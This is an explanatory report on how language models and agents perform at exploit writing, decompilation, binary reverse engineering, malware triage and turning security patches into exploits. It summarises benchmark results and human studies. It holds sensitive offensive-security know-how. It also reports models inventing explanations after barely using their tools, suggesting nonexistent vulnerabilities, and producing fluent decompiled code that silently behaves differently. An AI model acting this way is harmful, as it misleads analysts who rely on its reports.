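One exploit that Mythos Preview wrote, for CVE-2023-6702, is hard to explain as memorization. It worked almost every time, while the known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed the approach it used in private with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about this particular technique.

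Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by using only attacks that became public after every tested model's training data ended. Their targets were 12 smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The agent had to find the flaw itself and then steal the money in a simulation. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The number of successes is more informative than the dollar total, which depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held. The results show that the model can produce new exploits without having seen the answers, but smart contracts don't involve the memory layouts that make V8 and the kernel difficult.

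## Recovering readable code from a compiled program

ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the agent the target's source code. Without source code, an analyst has to start from what a decompiler can reconstruct. Decompilers have existed for decades, and since 2022 researchers have tried to improve on them with language models.

### What the compiler discards

Programmers make source code readable to each other by giving values names such as `document_length`, grouping related values into named structures and leaving comments. The program can run without these, so the compiler drops the comments and variable names and turns each structure into a plain block of memory. The document's length becomes "the four bytes that start 40 bytes into this block". Function names can remain in the file as labels called symbols, but software makers often remove them before release.

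The compiler also rearranges the program to make it faster. GCC, a widely used compiler, has optimisation levels from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive), plus Os, which aims for small files. At the higher levels it may copy a short function into the places that use it, write out a loop's repetitions one by one, or delete code that has no effect. Many different source programs can compile to the same machine code, so nobody can recover the original with certainty. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), describe the practical goal as readable code that does the same thing.

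Conventional decompilers, such as the US National Security Agency's free Ghidra and the commercial Hex-Rays, work by fixed rules. They decode the bytes into assembly, a text form of the processor's instructions, and translate that into a simpler intermediate language. They then trace how values move and where the program can jump, infer types, and match patterns to loops and conditions. The resulting C-like pseudocode usually keeps the program's logic, but it is hard to read and often doesn't compile. Where the decompiler can't recover a type or name, it inserts a placeholder, such as `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type or `uVar1` for a variable whose name is gone.

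### Two ways to use a model

A language model can translate assembly directly into C, in an end-to-end system, or rewrite the pseudocode from a conventional decompiler, in a refinement system. Both approaches need ordinary software to decode the bytes. *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (2023) reports that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 could convert a binary file into assembly.

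Newer models still struggle with raw bytes. Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the same 50 small C functions in four forms, each compiled at O0 and O2. These are the shares of its answers that compiled and passed the functions' tests:

| What the model received | Passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 6% |
| Ghidra's intermediate language | 8% |
| Assembly | 25% |
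| Ghidra's pseudocode | 47% |

Ghidra's pseudocode works best as input to the model, probably because Ghidra has already done much of the analysis and its output looks similar whatever processor the program was built for. But the model may also repeat Ghidra's mistakes.

### Early tests of explaining, naming and rebuilding

Pearce and colleagues began with two short C programs, a server that deletes files on command and an industrial controller. They asked Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, about the original source, then about versions with random names, and then about versions they had compiled and decompiled. Codex described the file-deleting server correctly from the source, even with random names. From the decompiled code, it gave the purpose as "To create a backdoor on the victim's machine", though it still identified the function that deletes files.

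Codex's answers also depended on how the question was worded. With all names stripped from the code, Codex was asked what the controller did and answered that it printed the values of a cubic function. When asked whether the same code implemented a PID controller (a standard method for holding something like a temperature steady), it correctly answered "True", and it rejected the opposite statement. The open question would therefore have misled an analyst who didn't already suspect a PID controller.

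The main quiz used 19 programs, five of them real malware. Every true/false statement also appeared in a negative form, so always answering "true" would score exactly 50%. Codex answered 49.7% of 50,400 questions correctly, and 47.1% of another 4,320 about the real malware. The better-known total of 72,754 correct answers out of 136,260 (53%) also includes short-answer questions and runs for tuning the model's settings. Codex beat chance on some topics, such as whether a program uses a network.

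GPT-4 was a clear improvement on GPT-3.5. In one case study from *Exploring the Limits*, GPT-3.5 guessed some sensible names for a program that walks through a tree of data but got the logic wrong, while GPT-4 got both right. Pordanesh and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering*, tested GPT-4 on 15 malware programs whose source was public. They compiled and decompiled each one, asked GPT-4 to rename its functions and variables, and rated the names out of 3. The names scored higher for being understandable than for fitting the rest of the code, averaging 2.83 and 2.29 for functions and 2.49 and 2.09 for variables.

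In short written explanations, GPT-4 averaged 3.43 out of 5 for describing a program's main functions and 2.21 for describing the role of one chosen variable. It also answered eight yes/no questions about each of the 15 programs, and 31 of its 120 answers about the decompiled code were marked wrong. It did worst on whether the malware used stealth techniques, with wrong answers marked for seven programs, which is a serious weakness for malware analysis. The marking was imperfect because the answer key consisted of GPT-4's own answers about the original source code, which could also be wrong.

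Explaining code is useful, but rebuilding it is easier to check because a computer can run the result. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Decompile*, fine-tuned open coding models on millions of C functions paired with their assembly or pseudocode. They tested the models on 164 programming exercises, each compiled at four optimisation levels. The recovered code had to compile and pass the exercise's tests:

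| System | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from assembly | 30.5% | 11.6% | 10.4% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Ghidra alone | 34.8% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o, refining Ghidra | 47.0% | 34.2% | 28.7% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| LLM4Decompile 6.7B, from assembly | 68.1% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| LLM4Decompile 6.7B, refining Ghidra | 74.4% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 42.1% | 52.7% |
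| LLM4Decompile 22B, refining Ghidra | 80.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 57.9% | 64.2% |

Refinement worked better than end-to-end translation for both GPT-4o and the 6.7B models. Most of the performance lost to compiler optimisation was lost between O0 and O1. Real functions from GitHub projects were also much harder than exercises, with the 6.7B end-to-end model averaging 18.0% on them and GPT-4o 3.8%.

The models had little success against obfuscation, in which a developer deliberately scrambles a program's structure. One common technique cut the 6.7B refinement model's score from 52.7% to 5.2%, and another cut it to 11.6%. Malware authors have good reason to use such techniques, so results on ordinary code may be a poor guide to how well the models handle obfuscated malware.

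### Similar, compilable or equivalent

Hu and colleagues found that studies of reverse engineering vary widely in how they evaluate results, and Kohli and colleagues counted 53 measures in 22 papers on source recovery alone. Most of the results here use these:

- **Edit similarity** compares the recovered text with the original source. If turning one into the other takes d single-character changes and the longer text has L characters, the similarity is 1 − d/L.
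- **Recompilation rate** is the share of recovered functions that a compiler accepts. A stricter version also requires that the rest of the program can call the function, which needs the right number and types of inputs.
- **Re-execution rate** is the share that also give the expected outputs on a set of test inputs.

The textual similarity of decompiled code to the original source is a poor guide to whether it behaves the same way. When GPT-4o refined Ghidra's output in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the share of outputs that passed the tests rose from 20.1% to 35.2%, but edit similarity fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. Even LLM4Decompile's output had an edit similarity of only about 14%, partly because compilation had removed the original names.

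Tests of behaviour have a weakness too, because they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Suppose a thermostat contains this function, which decides whether to turn on the heating:

```c
int needs_heating(int temperature) {
    return temperature < 5;
}
```

A model recovers this from the binary:

```c
int is_cold(unsigned int degrees) {
    return degrees < 5;
}
```

The recovered version compiles and reads well, but an `unsigned int`, unlike an `int`, can't be negative. The 32 bits that represent −3 as an `int` represent 4,294,967,293 as an `unsigned int`, which is not below 5.

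| Temperature | Original | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | Off |
| 4 | On | On |
| 0 | On | On |
| −3 | On | Off |

A test suite written in summer might include only the first four rows, and the recovered function would pass. A conventional decompiler would probably avoid this mistake because processors usually have different instructions for comparing signed and unsigned numbers.

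### Code that builds but behaves differently

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often this happens. They created a small program to call each function, mostly automatically, and explored the original function with a fuzzer, a tool that generates many varied inputs. They then ran the recovered function on the same inputs and compared return values, changes to memory, crashes and hangs. They counted a function as a match only if it agreed on every input. Some inputs remain untried, so the true rate of agreement can be no higher than the measured rate.

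In one example, the function `decode6` converts a position in a list into a column and row, using bands six columns wide and a narrower band at the end. The ten tests published with it never reach the last band. SK2Decompile, a refinement system, merged the band-width variable with the constant six. Its output passed all ten tests but matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. LLM4Decompile rearranged a calculation in a way that made large numbers overflow, and its output matched on 66. The output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100.

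The study compares the two conventional decompilers with eight model-based systems. The researchers ran one of these, the general-purpose model GLM-5.2, both ways, and replaced DeGPT's outdated GPT-3.5 with a Qwen model. The table covers 291 functions from GitHub libraries and 287 with a known vulnerability. "Crash lost" means that an input that crashed the original does not crash the recovered version.

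| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: matches | GitHub: differs | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: matches | Vulnerable: differs | Vulnerable: crash lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra (conventional) | 75% | 74% | 1% | 30% | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays (conventional) | 81% | 78% | 3% | 23% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile (refining) | 90% | 62% | 28% | 64% | 38% | 17% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 (refining) | 80% | 71% | 9% | 31% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
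| DeGPT with Qwen (refining) | 74% | 69% | 5% | 30% | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| SK2Decompile (refining) | 41% | 32% | 9% | 11% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Idioms (refining) | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 (from assembly) | 41% | 28% | 13% | 23% | 8% | 11% | 4% |
| Nova (from assembly) | 11% | 3% | 8% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| AutoDecompiler (from assembly) | 7% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| SLaDe (from assembly) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

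LLM4Decompile raised the share of GitHub functions that compile from Ghidra's 75% to 90%, but the share that behave like the original fell from 74% to 62%. Nearly a third of the functions it got to compile therefore behaved differently from the original. Refinement fixed 42 functions that Ghidra had not recovered correctly and broke 77 that it had, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

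LLM4Decompile did better overall than Ghidra on the vulnerable functions, matching 38% against 27%, because Ghidra's output rarely compiled. But 25 of LLM4Decompile's 183 compiled functions, about one in seven, no longer reproduced the crash, so someone testing them for the known flaw would have concluded that they were safe.

Liu and colleagues attribute many of the differences in behavior to details that the models invented. A decompiler might show a value only as a location 40 bytes into a block of memory. To turn that into clean C, a model has to supply a named field and a type, but the binary contains neither. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an introduced field, type or called function behaved differently, compared with 20% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the inventions cause the differences, because complicated functions may lead to both more invention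 and more error, but the gap remained among functions of similar length. DeGPT, which edits the pseudocode in place and leaves most placeholders unchanged, invented very little, and its results were close to Ghidra's.

Fixed tests are still worth having. On three older collections of functions that come with tests, 12,133 outputs passed every test, and only 4.9% of these differed from the original on the generated inputs. Most of the outputs that differed gave a wrong result without crashing. The risk is larger in real projects that have no tests for individual functions, where successful compilation may be the only check.

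How researchers prepare a decompiler's output also matters a great deal. Ghidra alone passed the tests for 81% of the programming exercises in this study but only 20.1% in Tan and colleagues' study, which used almost the same exercises. Some of the gap may come from differences in optimisation levels and in help with missing type definitions, without which correct pseudocode fails to compile. LLM4Decompile's advantage over Ghidra therefore looks much larger in the 2024 results than in the 2026 ones.

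### Other processors, optimisation levels and languages

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Kohli and colleagues break down their results by optimisation level, for eight model-based methods. They compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, which makes 45,000 test cases. The methods that use a general-purpose model all ran on Gemma 4 31B.

| Method | Model's input | Compiles and can be called | Passes tests | Passes at O0 | Passes at O3 |
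|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudocode | 64% | 58% | 64% | 54% |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudocode | 47% | 35% | 42% | 32% |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudocode | 53% | 33% | 42% | 30% |
| LLM4Decompile | Pseudocode | 42% | 26% | 32% | 25% |
| DeGPT | Pseudocode | 30% | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

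The averages understate how well the three assembly methods do on code for ordinary 64-bit PCs, which they were trained on. Their pass rates were 22% to 26% on that kind of processor and 7% or less on every other kind. But even on 64-bit PCs, LLM4Decompile did better with pseudocode (32%) than with assembly (22%).

Agent4Decompile leads because it tries repeatedly, using error messages from compiling and running the code. In a separate test with Gemma, a single round of compiler messages raised the pass rate from 47% to 59%, so a lot of the code that failed to compile must have been nearly right. The repairs make the code less readable. On a readability index, Agent4Decompile's output scored only 0.05 above Ghidra's pseudocode, while FidelityGPT's scored 0.42 above it.

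Stripping the symbols barely affected whether the best methods recovered the right behaviour. The processor mattered more, and Agent4Decompile's pass rate was only 41% on the small ARM chips common in household devices, whose makers seldom publish source code.

Programs written in other languages were harder still to recover. Kohli and colleagues had a Claude model translate 50 of the C functions into five other languages, compiled them, and asked Gemma to recover equivalent C. Given one round of compiler messages, Gemma passed 29% for Fortran, 27% for C++, 13% for Ada and 10% for Rust, against 59% for functions written in C. Binaries from some of these languages contain a lot of supporting code that has no direct equivalent in C. Translated C functions are probably not typical of programs in those languages, so the exact percentages mean little.

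The 45,000-case comparison has no result for unmodified Ghidra, so it can't show whether the models improved on Ghidra's behaviour or damaged it. The pass rates also depend on fixed tests of the kind that missed the error in `decode6`, and the functions come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. The ranking may not hold for other code. SK2Decompile beat LLM4Decompile on functions from this collection in both 2026 studies, but on Liu and colleagues' GitHub functions its output compiled less than half as often as LLM4Decompile's. Neither study includes the strongest commercial models of 2026, which might do considerably better.

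### Finding mistakes in fluent code

Clean code lacks markers such as `undefined4`, which let an analyst see that something is missing and go back to the assembly. If a model recovers Tern's copying function and adds the length check that a competent programmer would have written, the listing looks safe and the analyst misses the bug. The model could also omit a check that the original has, and the resulting false report would waste a maintainer's time, as the ones sent to curl did.

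These studies did not test how people use the recovered code, which determines whether fluent mistakes do more harm than ugly listings. (The next section covers analysts who work with a model on a whole binary.) Pseudocode is slow to read, and tired analysts make mistakes too. Conventional decompilers are also sometimes wrong without showing it, as Hex-Rays was on about 3% of the GitHub functions. A readable version with an occasional error may be a good choice for a first look at what a program does, but it is a bad one when the conclusion depends on a single comparison or number, as it often does with a vulnerability.

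Several checks can catch these mistakes:

- A script can list every field, type and called function that appears in the model's version but not in the pseudocode. This is quick, but it misses changes such as the thermostat's, where the type is an ordinary one.
- A fuzzer can run the recovered function and the original on the same inputs. Liu and colleagues had the original source, so an analyst with only the binary would need to find a way to call the function inside it.
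- Program analysis can compare the two versions without relying on chosen inputs. Liu and colleagues cite D-Helix, which compares the original and recompiled binaries by treating inputs as unknowns, as in algebra.
- If the analyst knows the original compiler and its settings, they can recompile the recovered code and compare the machine code byte by byte. A match is very strong evidence, but even Agent4Decompile achieved one in only 22% of Kohli and colleagues' cases. Correct code often fails this check because the compiler chose different instructions.

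A simpler precaution is to keep the decompiler's own output beside the model's version. For 256 of the 291 GitHub functions (88%), Ghidra, LLM4Decompile or both matched the original, more than either achieved alone. Where the two versions disagree, the analyst at least knows which lines to check against the assembly.

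## Analysing a whole binary, alone or beside a human analyst

In all these checks, the analyst is assumed to know already which function to examine. If Tern's maker sells only the binary, the analyst starts with hundreds or thousands of functions whose names are just numbers, and perhaps only one contains the faulty copy. Researchers have tested language models on this larger job, as agents working alone and as assistants to people.

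### Deciding where to look

Nobody can read everything in a large program, so an analyst must first decide where to start. In Tern, the analyst might trace an error message about bad documents to the function that prints it, then follow that function's callers to the code that handles uploads. Along the way the analyst makes guesses, for example that a certain value is the document's length. Later guesses depend on earlier ones, so an early wrong guess can waste the rest of the day. Analysts usually record their guesses by renaming functions and variables.

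Analysts can't answer every question about a binary by reading its code. Kohli and colleagues describe four kinds of work: a quick survey of the file, reading the code without running it (static analysis), watching the program run (dynamic analysis), and testing it with chosen inputs. Analysts often return to one kind of work because of what they found in another. For example, some programs keep their real code compressed or encrypted until they run, so the analyst has to run them, copy the unpacked code from memory and start reading again.

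An agent uses the same tools as a human analyst, through its harness. A disassembler turns the binary's bytes into assembly and shows which functions call each other. It often includes a decompiler. A debugger pauses the running program at a chosen point and shows what is in memory.

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 solved an encryption puzzle in nine rounds. It first ran a scanner that recognised number tables from AES, a standard encryption method. It then read the pseudocode to see what the program did with its input, found the key in the program's data, and wrote a Python script that did the same calculation. Finally, it reversed the calculation to get the answer the program was checking for.

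### CREBench: 432 encryption puzzles

Each CREBench program encrypts whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored value. The agent receives the binary and Ghidra's pseudocode, and must find the one input that the program accepts. Chen and colleagues spent about 100 hours writing their own versions of 48 encryption algorithms, partly so that models couldn't recognise code from well-known libraries. They combined each algorithm with three careless ways of storing a key and three levels of difficulty. The first two levels are the compiler settings O0 (no optimisation) and O3 (aggressive optimisation). The third, Const-XOR, uses O3 and also scrambles the number tables that would identify the algorithm, which the program restores only when it runs.

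A conventional scanner recognised 20 of the 48 algorithms at each of the first two levels but only one at the third.

An agent earns up to 25 points each for naming the algorithm, extracting the key, writing code that reproduces the encryption, and finding the accepted input. Each of the eight models had three attempts at each puzzle, and the best one counted. GPT-5.4 averaged 64 points and found the accepted input for 59% of the puzzles, while GPT-5.2 averaged 59 points. The models differed more in how often they got full marks:

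| Model | Puzzles with 100 points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, o4-mini, Doubao-Seed-1.8, MiMo-V2-Pro | Below 6% each |

The weaker models could often name the algorithm or find a key, but they rarely got from there to a working answer.

Three human experts, one with more than 20 years' experience, attempted 48 puzzles at the hardest level. They had two hours for each and could search online but not use a language model. They averaged 92 points. On the same puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 48, a gap of about 45 points. It found 19 of the accepted inputs and the experts found 43, even though it had three attempts at each puzzle and they had one. The paper's summary gives a gap of 28 points, but this is a less fair comparison because it uses GPT-5.4's average over all 432 puzzles, most of which were easier.

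Some of that gap comes from the harness. With OpenAI's Codex in place of the researchers' plain harness, GPT-5.4 averaged 63 points on what appear to be the same 48 puzzles. On one puzzle, the only feedback the model had in the plain harness was that its final output was wrong. In Codex, it printed the intermediate values, compared them with the pseudocode and found its mistake. The exact advantage is uncertain, because the paper describes the comparison as single attempts in one place and the best of three in another.

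### How the agents got stuck

Models often mistook an unfamiliar algorithm for a famous one. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly answered "AES" 306 times, and Gemini wrongly answered "Twofish" 150 times. ARIA, which has a similar structure to AES, was among the hardest algorithms. The eight models averaged 14 points on it, compared with 92 on the much simpler RC4.

Naming the algorithm was also the hardest part for the human experts, but unlike the agents, they kept several candidates open until some detail ruled one out. With some types of encryption, they could also recover the input without knowing the algorithm's name. Agents sometimes kept trying to confirm the name when they already had enough information to finish.

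Attempts that never used the debugger averaged 33 points, while those that used it eight or more times averaged 13. Chen and colleagues don't think using the debugger caused the gap, and harder puzzles probably led to both more debugging and lower scores. But the logs show that the agent also used the debugger more skilfully in successful runs, typically to check one particular value. In failed runs, it often kept pausing and restarting the program without using what it saw.

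GPT-5.4 refused puzzles in nine of 1,041 attempts, and no other model refused any. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards are too weak. That seems harsh, because the puzzles are harmless and a model that refused such work would be useless to malware analysts.

### People and agents on the same two programs

Doria and colleagues found a much smaller gap between people and agents. Their nine models analysed two programs that 48 people had already analysed in an earlier study. The programs were RPC, a server with its own protocol, and Secrets, an encrypted file manager. Each has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code. Neither the people nor the agents could run the programs.

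The score measures understanding, with one point for each of seven facts in the written explanation, such as which encryption method the program uses. Each model analysed each program five times. Doria and colleagues ranked the people by points per minute, separately for each program:

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
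| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

On both programs, a statistical test ruled out the top three models being more than one point worse than the ten best people. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

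Comparing the agent and human scores requires caution. The scoring gives points for mentioning a fact, which may favour an agent that writes down everything it notices over a person who writes only what matters. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen them. Each person also had a language model's help on one of the two programs, so the human scores partly reflect that help.

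CREBench is also a stricter test, because a decryption script fails if one byte is wrong, while an explanation can earn full marks even if it leaves out details. The models differ too, since CREBench has no result for GPT-5.5 Pro or Opus 4.8. The results are therefore compatible. The best agents can explain a small program about as well as a skilled person, and slightly older ones were far behind experts at reproducing a disguised calculation exactly.

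### Two ways to read a program

The best people and the best agents looked at similar shares of each program, but in very different orders. People mostly followed calls from one function to the next, and kept going back. On RPC, 86% of their visits were to functions they had already seen, compared with a median of 8% for the top three models. These models usually jumped to an unrelated part of the program, read the code there and moved on, which Doria and colleagues call "greedy fetching". The difference on Secrets was similar.

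The best-performing agents also never renamed anything, although they had a tool for it. An agent doesn't need notes as long as everything it has read is still in its context window. Agents fetch more code partly because the decompiler's output is poor. Given the original source instead, the top models read much less of the program and understood it just as well.

Weak models often failed at using the tools before their ability to read code mattered. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful requests to the disassembler and then invented a complete explanation. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to navigate the binary itself, but 6.8 when the researchers put the entire pseudocode in the prompt. The leading commercial models as a group did not improve significantly with the full pseudocode, presumably because the best of them could already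 find what they needed.

### How much a model helps an analyst

The data on human analysts come from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). Its 48 participants were 24 self-described novices, who averaged two years' experience, and 24 self-described experts, who averaged six. Each person analysed two programs, one with a model's help and one without. The model could summarise a function, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. The default model was GPT-4o, which is now very old.

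Basque and colleagues measured points of understanding per minute. Novices improved from 0.04 without help to 0.07 with it, a 98% increase when calculated from the unrounded rates. With help, their rate was no longer significantly different from that of experts, whose own rate did not change significantly.

The improvement for novices could be much smaller than 98%. That figure is based on only 24 people (p = 0.03), and elsewhere the paper gives the novices' rate as 0.06 in what seems to be the same unaided condition. A second study, *REx86* (2025), does not clearly support a large gain. In it, 63 students on a malware course took part in a test of a small model trained to explain assembly. The share of students who solved the task ranged from 31% to 53% across three groups, but the specialised model had no significant advantage over the ordinary version or the control group.

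The experts' average was unchanged, but the model's effect varied by function. With a model's help, they worked about 2.4 times as fast on four functions that implement well-known algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. A model that recognises a standard algorithm saves an expert some routine reading, but checking its guesses about unusual code may take longer than reading the code.

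Wrong suggestions did the most harm when people asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw in RPC because the model had suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved. People who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities more often also tended to understand less of the program, although struggling participants may have been more likely to ask.

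Of the 96 written explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, ten with the model's help and ten without, so the model did not make people wrong more often overall. But only people who had the model's help described vulnerabilities that were entirely invented.

How people used the model seems to have mattered more than how often they used it. Nine of the ten best performers asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it, while the ten weakest asked roughly twice as many questions per function. Names that people chose themselves were associated with better understanding, but names that the model inserted were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces analysts to decide what the code does, and that a ready-made name lets them skip this step.

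### Why it matters who gains

A model's effect on misuse depends on whether it helps novices or experts. If it brings novices up to an expert's speed, more people can do the work, and the bigger worry would be ordinary criminals attacking badly maintained servers. If it helps experts, the number of capable attackers stays about the same, but they can get through more targets or attempt harder ones. Well-funded groups attacking browsers or phones would then be the bigger worry.

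The study's novices had two years' experience on average, though, and many other people could not have started the task. They also only had to explain a program, which is much less than exploiting it. A novice is less able than an expert to notice a wrong answer, and one expert in the study worried that novices would reverse engineer many programs without understanding them. For defenders, the same help could let a company give junior staff some of the work that now waits for a senior analyst.

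Newer agents may make this comparison less useful. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, scored far above most of the 48 participants, so an unskilled person could now get a better explanation from it than most participants wrote. Neither study tested whether that person could check the explanation or use it.

### Obfuscated programs

Both malware authors and companies protecting their products obfuscate programs. There is little evidence on how well agents handle obfuscated code. Neither of the programs Basque and Doria used was obfuscated, and Kohli and colleagues, who surveyed 246 papers, classified none as having undoing code protection as its main task.

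Every model scored lower at CREBench's Const-XOR level, a mild form of obfuscation, than at O3, mainly because the algorithm was harder to name. In one run, GPT-5.4 still recognised the Serpent algorithm from the structure of its calculations, without the usual tables. An agent could also run the program and read the restored tables from memory, but this requires careful debugging, which the models were bad at.

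Chen and colleagues left out professional obfuscation tools, partly because they make the code so long that it often won't fit in a model's context window. The older decompiling models that lost most of their accuracy on obfuscated functions were given only one function at a time. An agent facing a whole program would have the same difficulty throughout, and might not even find the important functions.

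### From puzzles to real software

All the results so far come from programs that researchers wrote for the purpose. Real ones are usually larger. Doria and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary Windows and Linux binaries and measured whether their pseudocode would fit in a model's context window. Even with room for a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 39.1% of the Windows applications were too long, compared with 1.9% of the programs that come with Linux. Assembly takes about twice as much space. An agent that reads everything once and keeps no notes would get into trouble with those programs. The measurement also says nothing about whether a model would understand the ones that do fit. (The next section covers tests on the Windows kernel.)

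The best evidence on real software comes from malware analysis. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (covered by SiliconANGLE in August 2025) describes an agent that receives a file with no information about its origin and decides whether it is malicious. The agent maps the program's structure, examines important functions with several decompilers and other tools, and records the evidence for each conclusion. A separate tool then checks the claims in the agent's report against that evidence. In one report, the agent claimed that a function was meant to interfere with debuggers, and the checking tool marked the claim as unsupported.

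Microsoft measured the agent's precision (the share of flagged files that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that it flagged):

| Files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers from public collections | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 difficult files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The difficult files are the more realistic test. They were waiting for human experts because Microsoft's other automatic tools had failed to classify them. They were newer than the models' training data, so the agent couldn't have memorised them. Recall was low partly because the other tools had already classified the easy cases.

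The published rates imply that slightly more than half of the difficult files were malicious. If about 2,200 of 4,000 were malicious, the agent caught roughly 570, missed about 1,630 and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files. Its warnings were worth acting on, but a verdict of "harmless" gave little evidence that a file was safe, and an expert would still have had to look at most of the files.

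As with the detectors of vulnerable code, the agent's precision would fall sharply if malicious files were rare. If one file in 100 were malicious, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, only about 6% of its warnings would be right. The agent looks useful for a queue of suspicious files but not for scanning everything on a computer.

These are Microsoft's own figures for a prototype whose models it doesn't name. Microsoft also gives no separate result for obfuscated files, although the effect of obfuscation on an agent matters most in real malware. Stronger models have come out since and might catch many more of the difficult files, but the puzzle scores can't show how many more, because CREBench's programs stay the same while malware authors can change theirs as soon as a detector starts to catch them.

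## Turning a security patch into an exploit

An analyst who has two versions of a binary can compare them and read only the code that differs. Most of the code is the same in both, and if the newer version fixes a flaw, the fix is among the differences. Security researchers call this patch comparison, or patch diffing. Software makers publish fixes to protect their users, but anyone who studies a fix can learn where the old version is weak.

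### From a changed line to an attack

Patch comparison involves triage, reverse engineering and exploit drafting, in that order. Suppose the new version of Tern has a redesigned menu, faster previews and a new check that compares two lengths. The attacker must first recognise the check as a security fix and judge whether the flaw behind it is worth the effort. They must then work out what the old version does without the check, and which documents would expose the difference. This means reading a few changed lines if Tern's source code is public, or comparing decompiled functions if it isn't. Finally, the attacker builds a document that crashes the old version and tries to turn the crash into an exploit.

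Tern's fix is unusually revealing because it adds a check, which shows an attacker what input would fail it. Another fix might only make a program release some memory slightly later, and the attacker would have to work out what sequence of events made the earlier release dangerous. Software makers can also disguise their fixes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes security fixes in its public source code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

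### When the patch gap opens and closes

A fix goes through several stages before it protects anyone. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, lists triage, development, testing, sometimes a review by partners such as mobile carriers, delivery, and activation, which often means a restart. If Tern's source code is public, the patch gap for one office might look like this:

| Day | Event | The office's position |
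|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer adds the fix to the public source code | Attackers can read the fix, but the office can't install it |
| 1–13 | The maker tests the new version | No change |
| 14 | The maker releases the new version and the CVE entry | The office can install the fix |
| 17 | The preview server downloads the new version | The old version is still running |
| 20 | Someone restarts the server | The office is protected |

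The gap lasts 20 days, and for the first 14 the office's only option is to switch Tern off. If the source code were private, the gap would open on day 14, when attackers could first get the new binary.

In the past, attackers often took longer than this. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. It also mentions WannaCry, a worm that struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix in 2017. WannaCry is a poor example because its makers used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the 59 days don't measure how long it took to develop an exploit from the patch. And nine of Mandiant's 25 flaws took less than a month to exploit, so patching slowly was already risky before language models could help attackers.

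### Eighteen Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how quickly the company's models could get from a patch to an exploit. They began with 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Fifteen of these shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 a month later. For each fix, the model received:

- the changed lines of source code, without the regression test, which checks that a flaw has not come back and can therefore show how to trigger it
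- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
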